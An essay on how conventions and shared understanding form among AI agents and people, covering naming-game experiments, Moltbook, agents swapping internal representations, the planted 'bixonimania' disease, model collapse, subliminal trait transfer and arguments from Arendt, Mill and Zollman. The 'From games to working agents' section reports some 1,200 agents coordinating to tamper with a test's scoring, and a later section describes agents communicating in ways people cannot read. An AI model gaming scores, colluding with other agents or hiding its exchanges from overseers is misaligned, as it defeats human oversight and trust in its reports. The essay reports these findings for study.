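These agents were specialised networks that had learned Hanabi by playing it millions of times. Language models, by contrast, start with a common language and can reason about what a stranger might do. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) tests how far this helps. Each coding agent works in isolation to write a program that plays Hanabi with programs written by other agents. The instructions warn them not to rely on a convention that works only if both players use it. An agent that expects a stranger can prepare in this way, but this is harder for one whose group has long had its own convention if it has no reason to think its next partner uses a different one.

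### When it pays to keep one's own convention

The scoring from the naming game can show when such a group should change. Suppose the assistants from Marta's provider all take "reasonable cost" to mean the cheapest quote, and those from Owen's take it to mean the price of an identical replacement. A share *q* of each assistant's meetings is with the other group. Two assistants gain 100 points if they mean the same thing and lose 50 if they don't, and they cannot tell in advance which group a partner belongs to.

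An assistant that keeps its own group's meaning matches in a share 1 − *q* of its meetings, so on average it gets

100(1 − *q*) − 50*q* = 100 − 150*q*.

If it alone switches to the other group's meaning, it matches only in the share *q*, and gets

100*q* − 50(1 − *q*) = 150*q* − 50.

| Share of meetings with the other group (*q*) | Average points for keeping | Average points for switching alone |
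|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −50 |
| 0.2 | 70 | −20 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 40 |

At *q* = 0.2, members of both groups average 70 points a meeting. They would get 100 if they all used the same convention, but an assistant that switched alone would average −20. So the groups can stay apart even though every member would be better off if they merged. As contact between the groups increases, members lose more points to the split, but switching alone doesn't raise an assistant's score until *q* passes one half.

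A large enough block of assistants could end it by switching together. If a share *f* of one group has already gone over, switching pays for the rest once

*f* > (1 − 2*q*) / (2(1 − *q*)).

With no contact between the groups, half of one group has to switch first. That share falls to 37.5% at *q* = 0.2 and to about 17% at *q* = 0.4. Real agents don't follow the formula exactly, but Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that their agents reasoned in roughly this way, mostly choosing the letter their recent partners had used most, which is also the letter with the highest expected score.

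The size of the groups matters too. Suppose one group has 100 assistants, the other has 1,000, and every assistant has the same number of meetings. If the small group has 60% of its meetings with the large one, the large group has only 6% of its meetings with the small one. Members of the small group then gain by switching to the large group's convention, while members of the large group lose little and have no reason to change. If everybody meets at random, the smaller group is always in this position. Two conventions last longest when most meetings are between members of the same group, as they might be if a company's assistants mostly dealt with each other.

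An assistant that could tell which group its partner came from would not have to choose one meaning, because it could use that group's meaning and match every time. One purpose of common protocols is to make this possible.

### Whose convention wins in a mixed group

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models with different habits interact in a group. They formed groups of 24 agents from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family, such as Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Before the game began, they filled each agent's memory with its model's label, a meaningless string of five letters. At each meeting, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory. The agents received no points and no instruction to agree.

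In all seven families, the group most often adopted the strongest model's label. In groups with only two models, tested in four families, the group adopted the larger model's label between 67% and 83% of the time. Every agent could meet every other, so even in these two-model groups an agent had slightly more than half its meetings with agents running the other model. By the arithmetic above, a separate convention stops being worth keeping at that point.

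Minegishi and colleagues suggest that stronger models win because they stick more consistently to whatever is most common in their memory. They describe this with a number *w* for each model, its *assertion strength*. If *x* is the share of the population's speech that uses a model's label, the label spreads at the rate

*x*(*wx* − average),

where the average is the sum of *wx*² over all the labels. For Google's Gemma 4 models, the estimated strengths are 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. When each label has a third of the speech, *wx* comes to 1.15, 1.06 and 0.84, and the average is 1.02. The small model's label therefore shrinks at once, and the large model's grows fastest. In the experiment, the large Gemma model won 78% of the time. The formula predicted the population's movements only moderately well from one round to the next, with a correlation of 0.65.

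When the researchers mixed models of similar size from different families, none clearly dominated. The three labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, compared with the third each would win by chance. So if Marta's and Owen's assistants ran on equally capable models from rival companies, it would be hard to predict which assistant's habits would spread.

Models may also differ in how often they propose new terms. In *KoAGE* (2026), a study of newly coined Korean words, mixed groups of four models had to name unfamiliar things. They produced 31 shared names in 32 sessions, and two of the models, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, proposed 25 of them. The first speaker proposed the winning name in only eight sessions, so speaking first does not fully explain the difference.

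### From games to working agents

Some of these findings probably carry over to agents that companies use. Minegishi and colleagues tested models released in 2026, so agreement through repeated meetings is not limited to the older models that Ashery and colleagues used. Large groups of agents also exist outside the laboratory. Passaro and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while coordinating to tamper with the scoring of a test. Hundreds of thousands more have joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

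The exact numbers are much less likely to carry over to real agents. The critical mass of 3% comes from simulated agents that choose between two words, remember five meetings and never receive an update. Real agents write long messages, use tools and follow instructions from their companies. A developer can also impose a convention on all its agents at once, or break one by accident when it releases a new model.

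A deeper problem, according to Anagnou and Salge, is that the experimenters set the agents' goals. A naming-game agent has an explicit score to maximise, whereas a company might tell its purchasing agent only to "get a good deal", and the agent's training may also incline it to help the supplier's agent. Nobody has specified how much each aim counts, so researchers cannot work out such agents' conventions from a table of payoffs. Anagnou and Salge suggest replaying the logs of working systems with some contact between agents removed, to see whether a shared habit survives. They would measure what agents do rather than what they say, because an agent may apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again.

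Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment closer to real business, in which pricing algorithms, not language models, repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish any that undercut the rest. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, the prices they settled on varied. Here too, each group's history determined the price it settled on, which affected what customers would pay.

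In the naming game, an agent learns immediately when it has failed to match, which leads it to change. Marta's and Owen's assistants got no such signal from the fence deal. Unless somebody tells them about the misunderstanding, both will remember the deal as a success, and each will use "reasonable cost" the way it did before.

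## How text and talk between AI systems drift from human understanding

The misunderstanding over the fence could spread well beyond Marta's street if Owen's assistant posted a summary of the deal on a forum where agents swap advice about household disputes.

1. **Agents write.** The post says that both sides accepted the "reasonable cost". It leaves out the quotes, which would have shown a reader that the phrase had two meanings.
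2. **Other models read and cite it.** An assistant elsewhere cites the post as an example of normal practice. Its user sees a link and has no reason to suspect that the source records a mistake.
3. **Later models train on the result.** A developer collects the forum, along with answers that cited it. If there are enough such posts, the next model uses the phrase as Owen's assistant did, and there is no longer a link to check.
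4. **People receive it.** A third neighbour asks a chatbot what a reasonable cost is, gets a confident answer and starts using the phrase that way.

This can happen without anyone lying. Researchers have mostly studied the steps separately, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### A social network for agents

The largest public collection of writing by agents for agents is on Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities, while people are only supposed to watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers. At set intervals, the software prompts the agent to download a checklist from Moltbook and work through it.

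The agents soon developed some distinctive phrasing. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) counted 12,026 uses of "my human", meaning the agent's user, in the first three and a half days, or about one for every eleven messages. The agents may have picked up the phrase from each other or from their setup files. Just over a third of all messages were exact copies of others, so a count like this partly measures copying.

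Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, looked for shared habits in a month of activity by 148,000 agents. In the 189 communities with at least 100 posts, they grouped similar posts and had a language model judge whether each group followed a clear norm. About 69% of the communities had at least one group that the model judged to follow one. But a recurring type of post is a convention only if agents keep to it because others do, and grouping similar posts cannot establish that.

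Feng and colleagues also found agents objecting when others broke the norms. Almost 600,000 of the million posts in their data were automated messages for a token-trading scheme called mbc-20. In communities unrelated to such schemes, agents discussed these messages in 886 posts and complained about them in 305 of those, some with lines such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Agents also complained in communities that had received no spam. The agents could clearly state a norm, but they may not have learned it on Moltbook, since models train on many years of people complaining about spam.

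### Whether the agents learn from each other

Most exchanges on Moltbook are too short for much learning. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.3 million posts from 40 days and found that 91.4% of authors never returned to a thread they had started. On Reddit, authors take part in 30–40% of their own threads. Only 3.3% of interactions on Moltbook were reciprocal, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. Holtz's figure for the first few days was about 20%, still below the human range.

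The agents also seem to change little through contact with each other. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that the average content of a day's posts settled quickly, while individual posts stayed very different from each other. Agents barely adapted to those they talked to or to the votes they received. No account stayed influential for long, and the agents had no shared memory of which accounts mattered.

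Feng and colleagues reach a different conclusion about votes. They found that popular agents posted more after their most upvoted post than before it, and took this as a response to the upvotes. But the same pattern would appear if upvotes were easier to get in the site's busy early days.

In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the lack of lasting change. They inspected OpenClaw and concluded that an agent's output depends mainly on the text the software has just given it: its identity file, its stored notes and the posts it is reading. An agent may reuse a phrase because it appears in the feed, and stop once it is gone. The phrase can still spread, because each reuse exposes other agents to it. A habit can therefore persist on the platform even though no agent has learned it.

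### How much people steered

In its first weeks, Moltbook became famous for agents that founded a religion called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete and appeared to invent a private language. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much of this the agents did on their own. Agents post at regular intervals when they follow their schedule, and at irregular ones when a person prompts them. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their average, and treated a result below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence.

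| Timing of posts | Share of 9,838 agents |
|---|---|
| Regular (below 0.5) | 15.3% |
| In between | 29.9% |
| Irregular (above 1) | 54.8% |

None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. A shutdown in early February tested the method. Owners had to log their agents in again by hand, so agents with attentive owners should have come back first. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

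This supports the link between irregular timing and an attentive owner, but not every irregular post came from a person's prompt, and an agent that posts on a regular schedule can still be saying what its owner dictated. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that Moltbook's public record gives only limited evidence of how autonomous its agents are.

Moltbook itself also steered the agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared old versions of its instruction files and found that new limits on posting changed behaviour immediately. Agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until the platform made it a step in the checklist.

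So far, Moltbook is weak evidence that AI agents have a culture, in the sense of habits they learn from each other and keep. Its agents share habits, but many of these could come from similar models, the same instructions and whatever is in the feed. The studies cover only one platform's first weeks, and agents with better memories might behave differently. Moltbook shows that one company can change how tens of thousands of agents behave by editing a file, which is much faster than any human culture changes.

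### Familiar topics, different writing

Agents' writing can differ from people's even if the agents have no culture of their own. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on the same topics. The agents used 64% fewer words for negative emotions in their posts and 34% fewer tentative words, such as "maybe", in their comments. A person who found these comments in a search would see claims made with less doubt than people usually express.

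Goyal and colleagues also compared the words and ideas each group associated with a topic. The associations only partly overlapped. They differed most in communities for sharing personal troubles and least in those about consciousness, where the agents closely reproduced human philosophical discussion.

### When agents leave ordinary language behind

Moltbook's agents write in words that people can read, but earlier experiments showed that agents can stop doing so when their reward depends only on completing a task.

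*Deal or No Deal?*, a 2017 paper by Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook, describes a well-known case of this drift. The researchers trained two agents on human negotiations over books, hats and balls, then rewarded them for getting good deals. When both agents kept learning from their negotiations with each other, their messages drifted away from English. The reward did not depend on whether people could read the messages. The researchers prevented the drift by letting only one agent learn while the other stayed fixed.

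In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge "Naturally" in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) studied two agents that started with no language. One could see an object, and the other had to find out two of its properties, such as colour and shape, by exchanging symbols with the first. When they had plenty of symbols, the agents succeeded by giving whole objects their own codes, so they had nothing like a word for "blue". Their high scores did not measure whether a person could understand the code. The code became more like human language only when the researchers restricted the vocabulary and the answering agent's memory.

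The codes that AI agents develop to communicate with each other can be inefficient. People tend to use short words for common things, but Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in *Anti-efficient Encoding in Emergent Communication*. Their agents used longer messages for common items until the researchers penalised length, so the form of a code depends on what the agents' designers reward.

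Language models start from human language, so they have less need to invent a code. The newer way to save effort is to skip words. Before a model produces a word, it computes a long list of numbers that represents the text so far and what might come next, and choosing a word discards most of this information. A choice among 100,000 word pieces conveys at most about 17 bits, while an internal state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, takes up about 65,500 bits. Much of that may be useless to another model, but the difference explains why researchers want to pass the numbers on directly.

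In *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (2023), Pham, Liu and colleagues had models debate problems by exchanging weighted blends of possible words instead of single words. This improved their results by up to 5% over debate in ordinary language. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu, Min and colleagues trained a connector that passes one model's internal record of a text to another. This method was about 3–5% more accurate than exchanging text, and about twice as fast.

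When AI models exchange internal representations instead of text, a person may be able to read the request and the final answer but not the exchange in between. A model could summarise the exchange afterwards, but that summary would be a new text and might omit something important. The receiving model needs a compatible design or a trained connector, so if the method spreads, agents in one company's system might share internal representations with each other and use plain text with everyone else. They would then have more common ground with each other than with people or systems outside the group.

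### How an invented disease gained a citation

Readable text can also mislead once it enters the public record. The clearest example is bixonimania, an eye disease that academics invented in 2024. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, named it and attributed it to blue light from screens. Her team planted it in just two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

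The papers about the invented disease contained obvious clues that they were fake. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, the researcher said that the main author's name translates as "the Lying Loser" and that the funders included the Galactic Triad. One paper also stated that it was entirely made up.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini explained its cause. Some people had asked about the disease by name, but others had only described their symptoms. In Osmanovic Thunström's own tests, models first suggested ordinary conditions such as allergies, then bixonimania after ruling those out.

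She says the experiment shows how text from the web enters training data, but the chatbots more likely found the planted texts by searching the web. The first wrong answers appeared within weeks of the texts going online, which is probably too soon for a new model to have trained on them. Errors from search would be easier to correct, because a search tool can stop returning a page as soon as someone removes it, whereas a trained model may keep repeating what the page said.

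In November 2024, the disease appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, a real condition. They found that patients with severe cases averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 for mild cases. They wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form" of the condition, linked it to blue light, and cited one of the fake papers.

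The new paper repeated the claim without the jokes. Readers saw a serious sentence beside data from real patients, and had to open the reference to learn that its authors had made everything up. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the journal's mention made models treat the disease as more real, though she offers this as an observation, not the result of a controlled test. There is also no evidence of whether AI helped to write the paper, and people copied references they had not read long before chatbots existed.

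Correcting the record took two years, even though the disease's inventor wanted people to discover the truth. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026, *Nature* reported the hoax in April, and several chatbots then began to give accurate answers.

### Which texts models choose

A model that searches the web may tend to choose sources written by other models. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of product descriptions, paper abstracts or film summaries, with one text in each pair written by a person and the other by a model. The models chose the item with the AI-written text more often than human raters did. There were few raters, so the comparison with people is less certain than the models' preference. Even if the AI-written text was sometimes better, people should then have chosen it as often as the models did.

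Even a modest preference for AI-written pages could add up. Suppose AI has written 10% of the pages on a subject, and assistants are 1.5 times as likely to pick an AI page as a human one. AI pages will then make up about 14% of what they cite. If each round's cited pages became the pool for the next, AI pages would be in the majority by the sixth round. Real pools don't turn over so completely, because people keep writing and old pages remain. But a reader who saw only the citations would have no sign that the mix was changing.

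Links can have a similar effect. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) found that agents linked to Moltbook itself more often than to any other site. Software that gathers training data by following links could therefore collect much more text from Moltbook. Marchal and colleagues expect agents to act more as archivists, sorting and reorganising records. The agents could then affect which parts of the record people can still find and understand.

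### What later models learn

Brach and colleagues tested how training on agents' writing affects a model. They tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on Moltbook posts and another on the same amount of text from Reddit. They then gave both copies a test built around common misconceptions, on which the original model scored 36.6%.

| Strength of training | Score after Moltbook | Score after Reddit |
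|---|---|---|
| Low | 23.1% | 20.9% |
| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| High | 18.7% | 21.4% |

Training on Moltbook posts halved the model's score at the highest setting, but training on Reddit posts lowered it almost as much. Most of the loss seems to come from training on forum posts, whether AI agents or people wrote them. Developers also mix forum posts with much more text from other sources, which should dilute the effect.

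A better-known fear is *model collapse*, in which models trained on other models' output get worse with each generation. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits in different colours.

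When AI models learn from text written by earlier models, rare things are lost first. Suppose one text in 1,000 uses a local word for a kind of fence, and each generation of models learns from 1,000 texts sampled from the generation before. The first sample has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing the word, in which case no later model can learn it. Over ten generations, the chance of losing the word rises to about 84%. Common words survive, so the text still looks normal to most readers.

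Later work made collapse look much less likely. Shumailov and colleagues had already found that keeping a tenth of the original data in each round greatly reduced the damage. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that new text on the web usually adds to old text rather than replacing it. In their simplest mathematical case, error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation replaces the data, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting level if the data accumulate. Developers also now deliberately use carefully selected AI-written text, and their models have continued to improve.

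These results concern a model's average error, so they are less reassuring about rare words and minority views. If ten generations of models each add as much text as people originally wrote, and none of it uses the local word for a fence, the word's share of the data will fall to an eleventh of what it was. A model might recognise the word when a user types it but never use it unprompted.

### Traits that pass without being stated

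A model can also pass on a trait through text that has no apparent connection to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything not in the required format, then trained another copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

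The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins, which suggests that the trait is carried by small statistical patterns that affect only closely related models. The researchers also proved that, under certain conditions, a small step of training on a teacher's output moves a student towards the teacher if both started from the same parameters, whatever the output contains.

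A person who read every list would have found nothing about owls to remove. The same process could make models within one family more alike without affecting other families, which would widen the gaps between AI ecosystems. But these student models trained on one teacher's output, whereas text on the web comes from many models and people. Brach and colleagues mention trait transfer as a possible risk of training on Moltbook, but their experiment did not test for it.

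Pollak and colleagues point out that online discussion of AI, some of it extreme, becomes training data for later models. Posts about conscious agents on Moltbook, many of them probably prompted by people, could therefore teach future models how an AI agent is supposed to talk.

### When people start to sound like models

AI systems' word choices also reach people's speech. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2025) analysed about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. They found that the use of words ChatGPT favours, including "delve" and "meticulous", rose abruptly after its release.

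Some of the speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT helped to write. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) reduced this problem by using 22 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts. Words associated with AI became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms showed no clear trend. Neither study can prove that chatbots caused the change, because some of these words may have been coming into fashion anyway. People who make such podcasts also probably use AI more than most people do.

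If the influence is real, it brings people's vocabulary closer to that of models, and perhaps closer to each other's. As with messages that an assistant has tidied, the similar wording could hide differences in evidence, beliefs or standards of proof, even as those differences grow. Listeners are more likely to ask what a word means when it is unfamiliar.

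## How much people and AI systems need to share

Marta and Owen could settle the matter of the fence while disagreeing about the flood, the water company and most of politics. They don't need to close every gap between them, only to have enough in common to manage the rest. There are four candidates for what such a common frame must contain, from the least demanding to the most:

1. means of translation, so that each side can state what the other means and believes in terms the other would accept;
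2. agreed procedures for settling disputes, such as a recount or a court, whose results both sides act on even when they think them wrong;
3. an agreed body of facts;
4. agreed values.

The ranking is rough, because allies with the same values may have no way to settle a quarrel, and a procedure needs at least a few agreed facts. For example, an arbitrator's ruling won't settle a dispute between Marta and Owen if their assistants report different rulings.

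### An election, an outbreak and a contract

Suppose two parties dispute the result of an election. Translation helps them find out what they are disputing. Some people who call the election "stolen" may mean that officials forged ballots, and others that the news coverage was unfair, which a recount could not fix. To settle who takes office, they also need a procedure with a final date, and agreement on what the rules were, what the count was and what the courts ruled. They do not need common values, since people vote largely because they disagree about what the country should do.

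The losers also need a reason to accept defeat. *AI and Democratic Publics*, the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that a fair chance of winning later gives them one. A leader who thinks a rival would never give up power may refuse to hand it over.

An outbreak leaves less time. If cases double every five days and people take 20 days to agree on how the disease spreads, there will be 16 times as many cases by then. People need to share some facts early on, though not everyone has to accept them. If each case would infect three others in a population without immunity, the disease declines once more than two-thirds of people are immune (1 − 1/3). If each would infect 15, roughly as with measles, the threshold is 93%. These calculations assume that people mix at random, but doubters who live close together can keep an outbreak going among themselves even if they are a small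 part of the country. The decision to close schools depends partly on values, and an elected government can make it without everyone's agreement.

The assistants' contract over the fence required very little common ground. Marta can want the cheapest fence and Owen the best one, and they can still make a deal. But their assistants didn't translate between the two people's ideas of a "reasonable cost". If either assistant had asked which of the three quotes counted as reasonable, the misunderstanding would have come out. An arbitrator could help later, but only once somebody had noticed the problem.

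So none of the three cases requires agreed values, but living without them can take a lot of work. The Knight essay describes how American doctors, patients and donor families argued over an algorithm for allocating kidneys, and took a decade to reach a compromise that most could accept, though it did not entirely satisfy everyone. It also describes ISAIAH, a coalition of churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and other groups in Minnesota. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while the Muslim members, the Black barbershops and some rural members supported the ruling. The coalition held together, and the next year it helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority. Its organisers had been meeting for four hours every other Monday to practise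 negotiating their differences.

Both cases are successes selected to support the essay's argument, and the essay acknowledges that well-organised civic groups also helped the Nazis rise in Weimar Germany. Still, the cases suggest that a procedure works better among people who expect to deal with each other again. When two assistants settle a dispute in seconds, their users get no practice in dealing with each other.

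### Facts that people hold in public

*Truth and Politics* (Arendt, 1967) makes a classic case for a common body of facts. Hannah Arendt separates truths of reason, such as those of geometry, from truths of fact, such as Germany's invasion of Belgium in August 1914. If every geometry book burned, somebody could work out the theorems again, but an event would be lost for good without witnesses or records. Her example is Trotsky's part in the Russian Revolution, which Soviet history books left out.

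Arendt retells a story about Georges Clemenceau, who had led France in the First World War. When asked what future historians would say about who was to blame for the war, he said he didn't know, but he was certain they would not say that Belgium had invaded Germany. Arendt thinks each generation may rearrange the facts from its own perspective but may not alter them. She also thinks freedom of opinion is a farce unless people have facts they can rely on.

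Hannah Arendt's argument for shared facts requires less agreement than it may seem to. The facts she means are "brutally elementary", and people can agree on all of them and still blame different countries for the First World War. She also sees a danger in truth itself, because it leaves no room for debate and so has a "despotic character" in politics. She wants people to have facts in common so that they can look at them from different sides, and she thinks a person forms a better opinion by imagining an issue from many standpoints, including those of people who are absent.

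Arendt also admits that factual truth has weak foundations. When witnesses disagree, people can only call more witnesses, and most of them may be lying. This problem is worse when the witnesses are AI systems, because ten assistants that repeat the same forum post count as only one witness, however many users hear them.

A fact may also be of little use if everyone knows it only privately. Arendt observes that in Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Russia, talking about the camps was more dangerous than holding heretical opinions, even though the camps were no secret. This is probably because open talk turns private knowledge into common knowledge, which people can act on together.

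On Marta's street, too, residents might start a joint claim against the water company after one open meeting, but never after getting accurate information separately from twenty private assistants. But a meeting could just as easily lead them to make a claim against an innocent contractor. This is a reason to establish certain matters in public, not to make people think alike in general.

### The case for leaving people different

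John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a society loses something whenever it silences an opinion. The opinion may be true, or it may be mostly false but contain part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it will hold the true view as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it. A common body of facts that nobody may question would create all three problems.

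John Rawls gave a different reason in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought that free people who reason well will go on disagreeing about religion and morality, because the evidence is complex, they weigh it differently, and they have had different experiences. He called this reasonable pluralism, and held that a state could make everyone share one religious or moral outlook only by oppression. He hoped instead for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same basic political principles for different reasons.

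Neither argument justifies the kind of separation that private chatbots could produce. The benefits Mill describes come from people encountering opinions they do not share, and households that each hear only their own assistant can hold many different opinions without encountering one another's. Rawls does not require people to share values in most of life, but he expects citizens who argue about fundamental political questions to use reasons that others could accept, including uncontroversial scientific findings. If people no longer agree on which findings are uncontroversial, they cannot rely on them as shared reasons.

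### Researchers who hear less

Mill's claim that differences help people find the truth has a modern counterpart in models of scientific communities. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) imagines four medical researchers who know how well an old treatment works but don't know that a new one is better. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each tests the treatment they favour, so only the last two test the new one. By bad luck, each of these two gets results that are 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse.

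The most hopeful researcher started at odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94. Her own result multiplies them by 2/3, which leaves her at 56% and still testing the new treatment. If she also hears about her colleague's result, she multiplies by 2/3 again and falls to 46%. All four researchers then favour the old treatment. Testing the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such unlucky results is 16%.

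In Zollman's simulations, groups whose members each saw only two neighbours' results found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer. In the sparse groups, a run of bad luck misled only a few researchers while others kept testing. Because these groups were still connected, news of good results eventually reached everyone. Among all possible networks of six researchers, four of the five most reliable would have split in two if any link had been removed. The simulations therefore support sparse contact over dense contact, but not isolation.

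Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that the advantage is confined to difficult problems. In the original simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, raising the new treatment's success rate to 51% cut the advantage of the sparse network to less than two percentage points. At 52.5% it was gone. Larger groups also had little to gain. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the results were:

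| Who sees whose results | Groups that found the better treatment | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everyone's | 99.12% | 20 |
| Each sees two neighbours' | 100% | 1,977 |

Waiting almost a hundred times as long to gain less than one percentage point would be a bad choice in an outbreak. Sparse contact helps when researchers are few, data are scarce and the options are nearly equal. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer other remedies, such as having some stubborn researchers who keep testing an unpopular option, or requiring more evidence before anyone drops it. These remedies preserve a variety of approaches without hiding results. They also cite simulations in which better-connected groups did better when some members only wanted to promote their own view. A street with a contractor trying to avoid a bill is closer to that case.

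In a later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that variety matters mainly for hard problems. He reports that experiments with people broadly agree with the models that limiting what group members can see sometimes helps them search more widely and find better solutions. The drawbacks are delay and, in some models, a polarised community. Much less is known about AI agents. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) notes that the same network can help or hinder a group depending on how its members use the information they receive, and that agents' behaviour changes from one generation of models to the next.

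What people tell each other matters, as well as how many people hear it. Zollman's review describes a game in which players take turns to draw three marbles from a bag and announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first player says "red" and the second has drawn two blues and a red. The first must have drawn at least two reds, so the combined evidence is either even or in favour of red, and the second player says "red" too. Soon everyone says "red" whatever they have drawn, and the group can be wrong even when most of the marbles it has drawn are blue. The players share their conclusions without their evidence, much as a chatbot does when it gives an answer without sources.

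Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, distinguish two other things that people can share: what a theory predicts and how strongly they favour it. Their simulated scientists choose between the modern theory that burning takes in oxygen and the old one that it releases a substance called phlogiston. Half of them observe how much gas burning absorbs, which both theories predict equally well, and half observe the change in mass, which favours the oxygen theory. When the groups exchange only what each theory predicts, they come to favour opposite theories, so a working means of translation does not guarantee that groups converge. When they also exchange how strongly they favour each theory, both choose the oxygen theory.

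That outcome was good because the group with the telling evidence was right. Confidence can also spread from a mistaken group, and the experiment had only two theories, one of which fitted the facts. Hallgren and colleagues conclude that an AI system meant to help science should keep track of rival theories and report how strongly it favours each.

### Whose frame it was

Matthews gives the network newscast of the mid-1960s as his example of a technology that brought Americans' accounts of the world together. Many Black Americans saw the same news and distrusted it. After a summer of riots in 1967, President Lyndon Johnson's Kerner Commission examined the coverage. In its 1968 report, excerpted in History Matters' *The Communications Media, Ironically, Have Failed to Communicate*, the commission concluded that the media wrote "from the standpoint of a white man's world".

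Most of the reporting was sober, although the commission had expected it to be sensational. Of the 837 television sequences its analysts could classify, 494 were calm and 262 emotional. The bigger problems were who supplied the facts and who chose among them. Some reports, relying on overwhelmed officials, put the damage in Detroit at more than $500 million, when it was $40 to $45 million. Television tended to present the riots as clashes between Black and white people, although almost all the deaths, injuries and damage occurred in Black neighbourhoods. Black journalists held fewer than 5% of editorial jobs and fewer than 1% of the posts as editors or supervisors.

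News organisations responded with much more reporting on race and poverty, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Reviews forty years later still found many of the old problems, as Bill Moyers Journal recounts. The three newscasts had given the country a shared account of events, but people who had little part in making it had good reason not to trust it.

A single frame from AI would invite the same complaint. A few companies control the training, and the style that Sourati and colleagues describe leans towards the outlook of wealthy, educated Western men. The Knight essay adds that models tend to reproduce what is common in their training text, which may not be right. A model has absorbed far more points of view than a newsroom of 1967 and can set them out when asked, but users must know that something is missing before they can ask for it. Detroit residents could check the broadcast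 against what they had seen in their own streets and compare notes with each other, but a bias spread over millions of private answers is harder to notice.

None of this counts against having facts in common. The commission was able to show that the damage figure was wrong by checking it against an insurance estimate. But people need some way to challenge the facts they share, and the people those facts concern should help establish them.

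### Three trajectories

Pollak and colleagues describe three directions shared reality could take. In the worst, it splits into a separate reality for each user and their AI systems, who could lack even the means to translate between these realities.

In *paracosm proliferation*, people gather in many self-contained subcultures. A paracosm is an elaborate imaginary world, like those the Brontë siblings invented as children. Members of religious groups can need months of practice before an unseen being feels real, because at first they have to imagine both sides of the conversation. A chatbot supplies the other side, so Pollak and colleagues expect such worlds to form much faster. Each subculture could maintain its own reality, and its members might agree on facts and values, but none could support a lasting public world.

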